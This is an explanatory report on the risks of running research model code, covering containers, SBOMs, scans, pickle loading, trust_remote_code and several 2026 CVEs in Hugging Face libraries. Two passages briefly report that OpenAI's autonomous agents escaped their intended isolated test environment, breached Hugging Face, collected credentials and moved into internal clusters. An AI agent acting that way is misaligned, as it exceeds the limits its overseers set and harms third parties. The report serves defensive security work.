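# Hardened containers, software bills of materials and vulnerability scans as conditions for running research model code

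## What research model code is and what an unrestricted run allows

Machine-learning researchers routinely run code they did not write. One group publishes a model, and others download it with the scripts that load, train or test it. They run this code on machines that may also hold passwords, private data and the weights (learned parameters) of other models. They often run it in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs and partly isolates it from the rest of the machine.

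A laboratory can require security evidence before it lets research model code run freely. It may ask for a hardened container, which is an image stripped of unneeded software, kept patched, and started under settings that limit what the program can do to the machine and its network. It may also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, or a vulnerability scan, which checks those components against databases of known security flaws. How useful these measures are depends on what the code is, what it could reach while running, and which harms the laboratory wants to prevent.

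### What the code consists of

Research model code comprises the scripts, custom architecture code, weight files and dependencies (other people's software packages that the scripts rely on) that a researcher needs to train, load or test a model. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, a paper on checking machine-learning results, distinguish releases with code for both training a model and using the finished model (inference) from releases with only inference code and weights. With the second kind, an outsider can run the model but can hardly find out how its makers trained it. At all five conferences they studied, the share of accepted papers with public code fell markedly in 2025, and the share with public weights fell less. Some research model code runs as soon as the model loads, before any experiment begins. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) covers around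 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms.

Released software, such as a web browser, normally comes in numbered versions from people who test it, announce its flaws and ship fixes. Research code changes from day to day during a project, and the public copy is often whatever existed at the paper's deadline. *ReproBridge* (2026), which presents a benchmark built from 36 papers, reports that a person rerunning such a release may have to resolve incompatible dependencies, work out which configuration the authors meant, or repair a data loader. Each repair changes the code or its packages, so a laboratory may end up running something different from what it reviewed.

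Research model code has many dependencies, and authors document them poorly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the source code of 52 open projects for large language models and found 482 distinct Python packages, 388 of them from outside the standard library. About 60% of the packages appeared in only one project, so checking one repository saves little work on the next. Only 30 of the 52 projects had a file that lists dependencies, with 11.9 entries on average, and 75.8% of the projects with such files listed at least one version with a known vulnerability. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found even less documentation in the 380 repositories it examined, of which 37.6% specified their dependencies and 21.6% constrained the versions. Without such constraints, two people who install the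 same repository a month apart can end up with different software.

Most of this code gets little maintenance after publication. Of 28 tools for testing the robustness of machine-learning models, 22 had received no commit (recorded change) to their main branch in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, according to *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026). *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found many research repositories that their authors never updated after publication, often despite requests, and in the study by Liu and colleagues only 17.3% of the projects had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) points out that earlier work, including a study that found a median life of 15 days for computational-science repositories, mixed one-off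 scripts with software that its authors meant to maintain. That is a good reason not to apply these figures to large shared libraries, but a much weaker one for a repository that accompanies a single paper, which is what a laboratory usually wants to try out.

AI systems write a growing share of the code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents, AI systems that write and change code largely on their own, in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026. The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found such traces in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older projects. In more than 40% of the new projects, agents assisted with over a fifth of the commits. These are general GitHub projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines, larger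 than many papers' repositories, so the figures can't be applied directly to research code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits instead and found a lower share, with AI-attributed commits making up 6.7% of non-bot activity in the projects it followed in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December. Both methods miss agents that leave no trace.

### Images, containers and the shared kernel

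A container image is a packaged filesystem that holds a program and the software it needs. People seldom build one from scratch. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user typically starts from a Linux image and installs PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, on top. The package managers APT (for Linux) and pip (for Python) fetch the requested software and its dependencies, including indirect ones. To compute on Nvidia's GPUs, the chips on which most models run, the image also needs CUDA, Nvidia's libraries for that purpose. Each stage adds a layer of files, and an image inherits all the layers beneath. One TensorFlow image for GPUs had 39 layers and a compressed size of 2.67 GB. A flaw in a low layer therefore reaches everyone who builds on it, including people who never looked at it.

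Users share images through registries, servers that store images and deliver them on request; Docker Hub is the largest. An image there has a name and usually a tag such as "latest", which the publisher can move to a different image at any time. A digest identifies an image more reliably because it is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the content that changes whenever the content does. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec*, the common standard for images, requires a digest for each piece of content to which an image refers. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* explains that the identifier of a whole image is a hash computed from the hashes of its configuration and layers, so altering one file in one layer alters the identifier. Security evidence about an image should therefore name a digest, since evidence about "latest" may concern an image that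 the publisher has since replaced. A matching digest proves only that the image is the one named, and that image may still be malicious.

A host is the machine on which containers run, together with its operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files, devices and network connections. To create a container, the host unpacks an image and starts the program in it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but ordinary containers on a host all share the host's kernel. The kernel gives each container a limited view of files and processes, but a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can let a program escape its container and reach the rest of the machine. Isolation mechanisms are meant to reduce this risk. GPU jobs increase it somewhat, because the CUDA libraries are in the image while the driver that controls the chip runs in the host's kernel. NIST, the US standards institute,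 groups the countermeasures in its container security guide under six headings: the image, the registry, the orchestrator (which assigns containers to machines), the container runtime, the host operating system and the hardware. Evidence about an image, however complete, does not cover the other five.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to test a model that an outside group has published. The repository holds evaluation scripts, weight files and custom Python code that runs when the model loads. Its dependency file lists a dozen packages, but the accompanying container image, built on PyTorch and CUDA, contains 620 components because it also includes the Linux base, the GPU libraries and the packages' own dependencies. The laboratory would run the image on its GPU cluster, where machines share storage and jobs can read the credentials for it. That storage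 holds datasets and the weights of unreleased models. Nobody in the laboratory has read all the code or has a particular reason to distrust its authors.

### Restricted and unrestricted runs

Here, an unrestricted run has the ordinary access of a researcher's job on the same system, though the term has no standard definition. In a restricted run, the laboratory has limited at least one of five kinds of access. The table shows how the five apply to the invented cluster.

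| Kind of access | Unrestricted run | One possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connects to the internet and to other machines in the cluster | No connections, or only to approved addresses |
| Credentials | Reads the storage credentials open to the researcher's jobs | No credentials, or a short-lived one for a single folder |
| Data and weights | Reads and changes whatever the researcher can | Reads a copy of the test data and writes to one output folder |
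| Hardware | Uses GPUs on machines that also run other people's jobs | Uses one GPU on a machine with no other jobs |
| Persistence after the run | Can leave files, altered packages or further jobs behind | Ends at a time limit, after which the system deletes all but the checked results |

What an unrestricted run can do depends on the site. It has the same access as a researcher's ordinary job, which usually lacks administrator rights. The same code can reach more at a laboratory that gives every job broad credentials than at one that issues them sparingly, so narrowing the ordinary access of all jobs makes unrestricted runs less dangerous without any code review.

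The five kinds also interact. Code that reads the storage credentials but has no network connection cannot send them to anyone. But if it can write to a shared folder, it can alter a script that a colleague's job will run the next day with full network access, and that job could then send the credentials out. Intended limits also sometimes fail. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, although OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated test environment.

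Restrictions also stop some model code from running, because many repositories download weights or packages at startup and fail without a network. Researchers then ask for the restrictions to be lifted, and in the pre-run review someone has to decide what evidence would justify that.

### Known flaws, unknown flaws and intended harm

Code can endanger the cluster if it contains a catalogued flaw or an unreported one, or if its author wrote it to do harm. Evidence that helps with one of these risks may be useless for another.

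The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known software vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own identifier and is also called a CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Authorised organisations, including software makers, open-source projects and security researchers, assign the identifiers and publish a record for each. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives two counts for 2026 by 13 November, 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. A container image left unchanged since spring can therefore have many more known vulnerabilities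 by winter.

A known flaw does damage only if an attacker can reach it, for example by supplying a file that triggers it. If the invented image contains a picture-decoding library with a CVE, the flaw matters when the laboratory feeds the model pictures from strangers, and much less when it uses only its own. But publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of software and build attacks on "n-days", flaws that the vendor has already disclosed and patched. The researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a small fraction of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those months, but a remedy usually exists for these flaws, and an inventory matched against the catalogue can show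 where to apply it.

Unknown flaws have no entry for a scanner to match. Attackers sometimes find and exploit a flaw before the vendor learns of it, which makes it a zero-day. Half of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues traced went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in Python packages generally, so a component with no known vulnerabilities today may well have been vulnerable for years. Even after discovery, some flaws receive a CVE almost at once and others only after weeks or months, as Eylam Milner of the security firm Echo says in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

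CVE records are less complete for code that few people use. The CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, such as a laboratory's private scripts. Flaws in a published research repository are eligible, but someone has to find and report them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) makes a similar point about throwaway applications that AI assistants write on demand, whose flaws often never reach any registry. So the absence of CVEs for the invented repository's loading code is almost no evidence that the code is sound. Reading and testing the code can help, and restricting what it can do when it runs can limit the damage from flaws that reviewers miss.

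Malicious code does harm when somebody runs it, without an attacker having to send it a special file. The CVE Program forbids its members to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but permits them to do so when someone has modified an existing product to make it malicious. *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026), published by the security vendor Mondoo, reports 192,742 malicious packages and 48,175 CVEs in 2025, and notes that the packages have no CVE identifiers. The four-to-one ratio is a poor guide to model code, because 142,256 of the packages date from November alone and come from npm, the JavaScript registry, whereas model repositories draw mainly on Python packages. The lack of identifiers matters more, and it does not depend on the count. To guard against intended harm, a laboratory needs to know who built the software and from what source, and it needs someone to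 read the parts that no one else has checked.

The invented repository could contain all three at once. Its image might include an outdated PyTorch with a published CVE. The custom loader might have a mistake that lets a crafted weight file execute commands, and a line further down might copy the storage credentials to an outside address. A scan of the 620 components can find the old PyTorch, but not the loader's mistake or the line that copies the credentials, because neither has a catalogue entry to match.

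## How loading a model can run someone else's code

Researchers usually load a published model with one line of Python, and that line can run code that the publisher wrote. The model typically comes from a hub, a site that hosts models for download. With Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, the researcher passes the name of a repository on the hub to `from_pretrained()`. The publisher's code can run when the library imports Python files from the repository or reads the weights.

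### What happens during loading

The library first downloads a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. It uses these settings to build the architecture, meaning the layers and the operations that connect them. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it fills the architecture with random weights, then replaces them with the trained weights from the downloaded files. The files stay in a cache folder, so the library doesn't have to download them again next time.

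For most models, the Python code that defines the architecture comes with Transformers. If a new design is not in the library yet, its developers can add their own Python files to the model's repository. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that a configuration file cannot express a novel attention mechanism, so without the extra code every user would have to reimplement it. If the researcher consents, the library downloads and imports these files. Importing a Python file executes its top-level statements, so the publisher's code can run before the researcher has given the model any input.

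That code runs with the researcher's own privileges, so in an unrestricted run it can access everything an ordinary job can. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what such access can lead to. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) recounts Hugging Face's finding that a malicious dataset ran code on one machine in its data-processing pipeline. The agents then took control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Although they got in through a dataset, a cluster job that loads a model may be able to reach similar credentials.

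### Pickle files and safetensors

Loading a weight file can run code too. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the program that reads it, the unpickler, carries them out in order. An instruction can import a function and call it. This lets Python rebuild objects that need special treatment, but the format does not restrict which function the file may name, so a file that appears to hold only weights can execute commands as it loads. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

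PyTorch's developers have since narrowed the risk. From version 2.6, `torch.load` by default uses a limited unpickler, which accepts only arrays of numbers and a short list of approved types. Their announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, cites an intern at ByteDance who planted code in model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to attack training on a large cluster. The limited unpickler has also had flaws. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code despite the limit. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another flaw, which could let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's documentation for `torch.load` still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source, and any script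 can turn off the limit with one argument.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A file contains a short header describing the arrays, followed by the numbers. Transformers uses the safetensors copy of the weights if the repository has one. However, Siddiq and colleagues cite an analysis of two million models in which only 6.6% had adopted the format.

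A repository with safetensors weights can still contain custom Python files and evaluation scripts, and its configuration file influences which code the library loads. The format also does not protect against a publisher who trains a model to misbehave on particular inputs, since that model's weights are ordinary numbers.

### What the trust flags do

Transformers is supposed to import a repository's own code only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`, whose values are easy to misread. According to PyTorch's documentation, `True` adds the repository to a list of trusted ones and loads it without asking. `False` makes the library ask the user whether to trust the repository, rather than refuse to load it. The default, "check", asks only if the repository is not yet on the list. The list records repositories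 rather than versions of their files, so consent also covers code the owner adds later.

Both flags record the user's consent to run the code, but neither inspects the code or limits what it can do. Hugging Face recommends also naming a commit hash, the identifier of one exact version of the repository, so that the user does not load later changes. Some tools have set such a flag without asking the user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2609* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, describes this problem in LMDeploy, a program for serving models. Up to version 0.12.3, LMDeploy always set `trust_remote_code=True`. Version 0.13.0 fixes this.

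Developers often misunderstand the flags. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for the flags' names and kept 612 relevant posts. Two authors judged relevance separately with only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a senior author resolved their disagreements. Some developers believed the flag only let the library read metadata. Others thought naming a revision switched trust on, or the reverse. Many could not load a model because a library did not pass the flag on or a hosting service prohibited it. Some avoided the flag by editing the library or a copy of the repository, and then had to maintain the altered code themselves.

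Of the 612 posts, 519 were GitHub issues or pull requests, which people use to report and fix problems. The collection is therefore good evidence that these misunderstandings exist, but not of how common they are. Even so, a reviewer should not assume that someone has read the code just because a script sets the flag to `True`.

### Custom code on five platforms

Siddiq and colleagues also measured how much custom code the hubs hold and what automatic tools find in it. They counted a repository if it had the tag "custom_code" or contained files with names the loading functions look for. They included every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. The last four columns of the table give the share of repositories with custom code in which each tool raised at least one alert.

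| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

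Few models need custom code, but the number is growing. Publishers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families. Almost two thirds of the custom models there generate text. The total of around 45,000 probably includes duplicates, because OpenCSG began mirroring other platforms in 2024 and its count jumped that August.

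A repository often contains Python files that aren't used when the model loads, such as old training scripts. To exclude them, the researchers started from the files that the loading functions import and used a program called JARVIS to trace which functions call which others. This left 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files, about 52%. The tracing may miss imports that Python code chooses while it runs, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

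They then ran three static analysers, tools that examine code without executing it. Bandit searches for risky constructions in Python, Semgrep matches code against a library of patterns, and CodeQL traces data through a program. These tools find security smells, patterns that sometimes accompany a vulnerability. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts concerned `assert` statements, which halt a program when a condition fails. They make weak security checks because Python can skip them, but model code typically uses them to confirm the shape of an array. Another 11% concerned hard-coded passwords. Many of those are probably false alarms, because Bandit's rule flags variable names that contain "token", which in language-model code usually means a piece of text. The same word may explain why 98% of CodeQL's alerts on Hugging Face were about unsafe comparisons of secrets. Siddiq and colleagues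 take those alerts as a sign of weak security habits, but acknowledge that an attacker may not be able to exploit the flagged code.

Other alerts relate more directly to loading. Bandit found 3,803 places on Hugging Face where code downloads further files from the hub without fixing a revision, so the downloaded code or data may differ from what a reviewer saw. About 65% of the weaknesses that Semgrep classified on Hugging Face were unsafe deserialisation, mostly through pickle, and 19% were uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. These weaknesses make a loader dangerous if an outsider can supply the file it reads. They hardly matter if the loader's author is hostile, because the author can put harmful commands directly into the loader.

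YARA, the fourth tool, searches for text and byte sequences typical of malware. The researchers gave it 7,657 rules, which matched content in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of those matches were to the signature of JT, a file format for 3D engineering models, and most of the rest that the paper lists were to rules for detecting virtual machine checks. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to hide from analysts, but harmless software also makes such checks. The researchers call these matches malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results they report no clear evidence of embedded malware. Four scanners built for malware or unsafe model files (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) also found nothing in the code that loading reaches. The study therefore confirmed no malicious repository among the 45,000.

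Malicious repositories exist, though. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tool called MalHug identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Pluto Security describes a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter that carried a program for stealing passwords and keys. It had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before it was removed. Victims had to start the program themselves, so the attack did not depend on a flaw in model loading.

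As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning, which checked every upload for malware, unsafe pickles and exposed passwords. A user can still download a malicious model before the scan catches it. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity, not the safety of its code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution by hand, which is feasible with 16 repositories. None of the platforms isolates custom code in a sandbox while a model loads.

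### Code that ran after the user had refused it

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let Hugging Face's libraries run or store a repository's code without the user's consent. All the flaws in the table have fixes.

| Flaw | Affected software | Effect without consent | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, if the optional package "kernels" is present | Code runs | 5.3.0 |
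| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers from 4.53.0, when loading LightGlue models | Code runs | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 ("FaceHugger") | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | Code runs | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 (CERT/CC note VU#456290) | Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | Library writes code to disk but does not run it | 5.17.0 |

CVE-2026-5241 affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. While loading a nested part of the model, Transformers let the `trust_remote_code` value in the repository's configuration file override the user's, so the publisher could in effect consent for the user. Vulnerability databases differ on which Transformers versions had the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists every version before 5.5.0, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* dates the vulnerable code to 4.53.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only 5.2.0.

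Pluto Security found CVE-2026-4372, which also began with the configuration file. Transformers can fetch packages of faster attention code, called kernels (unrelated to operating system kernels). The library let a downloaded configuration file set an internal option that named such a package, then imported the package without checking for consent. Hugging Face shipped a fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report, but the CVE did not appear until 24 May, so vulnerability scanners had no entry to match for 81 days. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in one line among routine fixes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

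Zaban and Shani, of the security firm Zafran, gave the name FaceHugger to a group of flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In each case Diffusers checked for consent to run custom code while downloading a repository, but decided later which code to load. With CVE-2026-44827, the two stages used different rules for recognising custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had overlooked. With CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, so the repository could change between them. In Zafran's tests that gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. CVE-2026-44513 covers three cases reported by another researcher. In one, the check examined the wrong repository, and in the other two it never ran because the model came from a local folder. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) reproduces the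 maintainers' advisory on CVE-2026-44513. Their fix puts the check in the one function that all such code must pass through.

The cases with local folders matter to laboratories that copy a model to their own storage before reviewing it. Transformers had a similar gap, because it treated a repository's custom text-generation code as trusted if the code was in a local folder. The maintainers describe the fix in the commit *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, shown on the code-review site SemanticDiff. Zaban and Shani also found that some loading paths in Transformers could fetch newer code than the version the library first looked up. This affects only users who have already consented to running remote code, and the library prints a warning but runs the newer code anyway. Hugging Face acknowledged the weakness, and the researchers name no fixed version.

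The remaining flaw is less severe. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes it in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*. Transformers saved a repository's text-generation file to the local cache before it asked for consent. If the user declined, the file did not run, but it remained on disk, and a later load that the user did trust might pick it up from a reused cache. No patch was available when CERT/CC published the note on 1 September, but the 24 September revision lists one, so a review that relied on the first version would soon have been out of date.

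Pluto Security and Zafran demonstrated the flaws on test machines and do not report any attacks that exploited them. Both are security companies with an interest in alarming figures, and download counts measure how many installations were exposed, not how many were harmed. But the fixes and advisories confirm the flaws, and similar errors turned up in two libraries within a few months. A policy that forbids `trust_remote_code=True` is worth having, but it should not be a laboratory's only barrier.

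### Inspecting the repository's own code

Transformers and Diffusers are published packages, so a scanner can match their versions against the flaws above once vulnerability databases list those flaws. Custom Python files in a model repository have no package name or version, and inventories commonly omit them, so someone has to inspect them.

The reachability method helps limit that work. A reviewer can fix the commit hash, find the files that loading imports, and check those for network connections, commands, downloads and access to files outside the model's folder. Static analysers can point to lines worth reading, although most of what they flag will be harmless. Checking whether a current version of Transformers already supports the architecture is also worthwhile, because the laboratory may then not need the custom code.

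In the invented example, loading the model uses five of the repository's 14 Python files, about 900 lines in total. The main weights are in safetensors format, but an evaluation script loads an older pickle checkpoint with PyTorch's limit switched off, so the laboratory converts that checkpoint to safetensors in a restricted run without credentials or network access. One of the five files downloads vocabulary data from a second repository without pinning a revision. The reviewer checks that data and stores a copy in the image, and the laboratory changes the code to read the copy.

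The invented image contains Transformers 5.4.0. A scanner that uses GitLab's range reports CVE-2026-5241, while one that relies only on OSV's record of the CVE does not. The difference hardly matters for this model, because the laboratory has to set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the publisher's code run anyway. It matters more when researchers load other models from the same image, believing that no outside code will run. If the cluster's jobs share a cache folder, CVE-2026-80047 is another reason to upgrade. Version 5.17.0 fixes both, but custom model code often breaks when the library changes. If it breaks, someone has to repair the five files, and the reviewer has to read the changes.

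## Hardened images: removing software that the run does not need

Transformers is one of 620 components in the invented image, and the model probably uses only a fraction of the others. Image hardening removes the unused components and keeps the rest patched, while runtime hardening limits what the container can do once it starts. A laboratory can do either without the other. A container started from a stripped image can still read the cluster's storage credentials if it runs with a researcher's ordinary access. Running a container without credentials or a network connection reduces the damage it can do, even if its image has not been hardened.

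### How publishers harden an image

Hardening usually begins with a smaller base image. A general-purpose Linux image includes tools for administering a whole machine, and every image built on it inherits them. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 of the images that people download most, either directly or as the base of other images. The median image had 205 components, and 93.4% of the images had at least one known critical vulnerability. The correlation between downloads and vulnerabilities was -0.01, so more popular images were no safer. Official images, which Docker curates, had a median of 455 findings, against 886 for community images. These counts add up the reports of three scanners, including duplicates, so the ratio between them is more informative than either count.

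Hardened images often leave out the shell, which runs typed commands, and the package manager, which installs software. An attacker who breaks into a program often uses both to explore the container and fetch more tools. Leaving them out protects less when the container runs model code than when it runs a web server, because an image for model code has to include Python, and a Python script can read files, open network connections and download more code without a shell.

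A program in a container runs as root, the administrator account, unless the image or the person starting the container chooses another user. In the scan by Kapelinski and colleagues, 79.1% of images defined no other user. About 60% also contained programs that run with the privileges of the file's owner or group rather than those of the person starting them, which can help an attacker regain administrator rights. Even if an image defines another user, the person starting the container can override it. In *AI with Hardened Container Images* (2025), a lesson from Chainguard, which sells such images, the instructor trains a small image classifier in the company's PyTorch image with the option `--user root`, probably so that the container can save the model to a folder on the host. A reviewer therefore has to check the command that starts the container as well as the image.

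Pinning means naming the exact version of each package, so that a rebuild installs the same software. It also preserves known flaws, so someone has to update the pins and rebuild the image when patches appear. Docker Hub images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones. Rebuilding is often difficult. Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *ML in a Box*, tried to build images from the last committed versions of 1,803 Dockerfiles, the recipes for images, in open-source machine-learning projects, and 59% failed. Someone who inherits such a project may have to repair the Dockerfile before applying any patches.

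A library update that fixes a flaw may also change behaviour that the model code relies on. To avoid this, maintainers can backport the fix, meaning they apply it to the older version. One image contained the encryption library OpenSSL as version `1.1.1-1ubuntu2.1~18.04.6`. Ubuntu's maintainers stay on OpenSSL 1.1.1 and record their own changes in the rest of the version number. A scanner that reads only "1.1.1" may report flaws that the maintainers have already fixed.

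The publisher of a base image can patch only the software in that image. Red Hat, which sells Linux and offers hardened images, describes how it divides patching with its customers, with the help of Anchore, a security company. If a new CVE affects the hardened base, an alert prompts the customer to fetch an updated base. If it affects software the customer added, the alert goes to the customer's developers. The customer's share is large in machine-learning images, since Jebari and colleagues found that the base accounted for only 16% to 21% of the final size.

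### How much of a machine-learning image goes unused

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of unused software in machine-learning images. They ran 15 containers with TensorFlow, PyTorch and Nvidia software that trained, fine-tuned or served language and image models. As each container ran, they logged its system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel) to find which files it opened, then deleted the rest. They repeated the whole task with three of the reduced containers. Accuracy was the same and running times were almost the same, even for a 13-day training run.

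Deletion reduced the containers' size by 36% to 80%, and by more than half in 13 of the 15. It also removed 66% to 99% of the CVEs that Grype, a vulnerability scanner, had found. The researchers checked whether the files linked to each CVE were still there rather than rescanning the containers, because scanners identify packages from records that the deletion had also removed. The table shows six of the containers.

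| Container and task | Size removed | CVEs before | CVEs after | Critical CVEs before | Critical CVEs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.4, tuning BERT | 65% | 1,612 | 425 | 13 | 12 |
| PyTorch 1.12, tuning BERT | 80% | 390 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Nvidia's PyTorch 1.11, tuning BERT | 78% | 1,836 | 346 | 66 | 54 |
| Nvidia's TensorFlow 2.4, tuning BERT | 76% | 2,611 | 897 | 41 | 27 |
| Nvidia's TensorFlow 2.6, training EfficientNet | 51% | 2,112 | 655 | 36 | 28 |
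| TensorFlow Serving 2.4, serving ResNet | 53% | 887 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the CVEs that disappeared were of medium or low severity, while most of the critical ones remained. If a laboratory blocks every image with a critical CVE, deleting unused files will rarely change the decision. Deletion still helps a reviewer decide where to start, because the remaining CVEs belong to software that the task opened.

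Generic packages, such as system tools and encryption libraries, accounted for at least two thirds of the CVEs in every container. In the container serving ResNet, 462 of the 887 CVEs belonged to `linux-libc-dev`, a package of header files that compilers read when building programs that call the Linux kernel. The flaws are in the kernel itself, and a container uses the host's kernel, so deleting the headers removed more than half of the findings but barely reduced the risk.

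Machine-learning packages took up most of the space but had few CVEs. The main exception was TensorFlow, with 218 in version 2.6.0, compared with one in PyTorch 1.12.1. The researchers ask whether such packages are safer or fewer people have looked for flaws in them. Either way, the disk space saved is a poor measure of security. Nvidia's cuDNN library takes up about 1.55 GB, and several containers used little more than one 155 KB file from it.

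These images date from 2020 to 2022, and the 15 containers came from only eight distinct images, some of them running several tasks. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Debloating Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2025), reprints the study without repeating it on newer images, and includes later work by the same group. *BLAFS* (Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) reduced two training images from Amazon Web Services, of 11.0 GB and 16.8 GB, by 85% and 83%, so large training images still seem to consist mostly of files that a given job never opens. In a separate test on ten containers, the same method removed up to 89% of CVEs, but the researchers deliberately used slightly older versions. A laboratory using a current image may not get the same reductions in CVEs as the study found in the 2020–2022 images.

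### Research code that changes every day

Deleting the files that a profiling run did not open works well if later runs do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues justify it for machine learning by arguing that a deployed container performs one task, such as training or serving. But in their tests of the TensorFlow 2.4 image, tuning BERT required 2.22 GB of files and training ResNet required 3.90 GB, so a copy trimmed for BERT would lack at least 1.68 GB of what the ResNet run used.

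*The Cure is in the Cause* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trimmed 20 popular application containers after running only the simplest task for each, then tried all the tasks they had prepared. Eighteen containers passed. The other two each failed one task, because the trimming had deleted a site map in one and a directory in the other. The 20 containers ran web servers, databases and similar programs, each with two to seven foreseeable tasks. Research code is less predictable. Of the 1,993 machine-learning Dockerfiles that Jebari and colleagues classified, 29.2% were for interactive environments in which developers run whatever commands they need.

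The tools can also miss files that the profiled run did use. Cimplifier and SlimToolKit, two older programs, begin recording after a container has started, so they may delete CUDA libraries that it loads at startup. In the *BLAFS* tests they produced working versions of only 7 and 8 of 22 containers. BLAFS, which records file use from within the container's filesystem, succeeded with all 22. If the run opened any file in a Python package, BLAFS can also keep the whole package and its dependencies.

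In BLAFS's security-hardened mode, a container that needs a deleted file gets an error. The error may come days into a training run if the code first needs the file when it saves its results. In the dynamic mode, the container fetches the file from remote storage, which keeps the experiment going but requires a network connection that a restricted run may not have. This mode also lets an attacker retrieve the software that the laboratory meant to remove.

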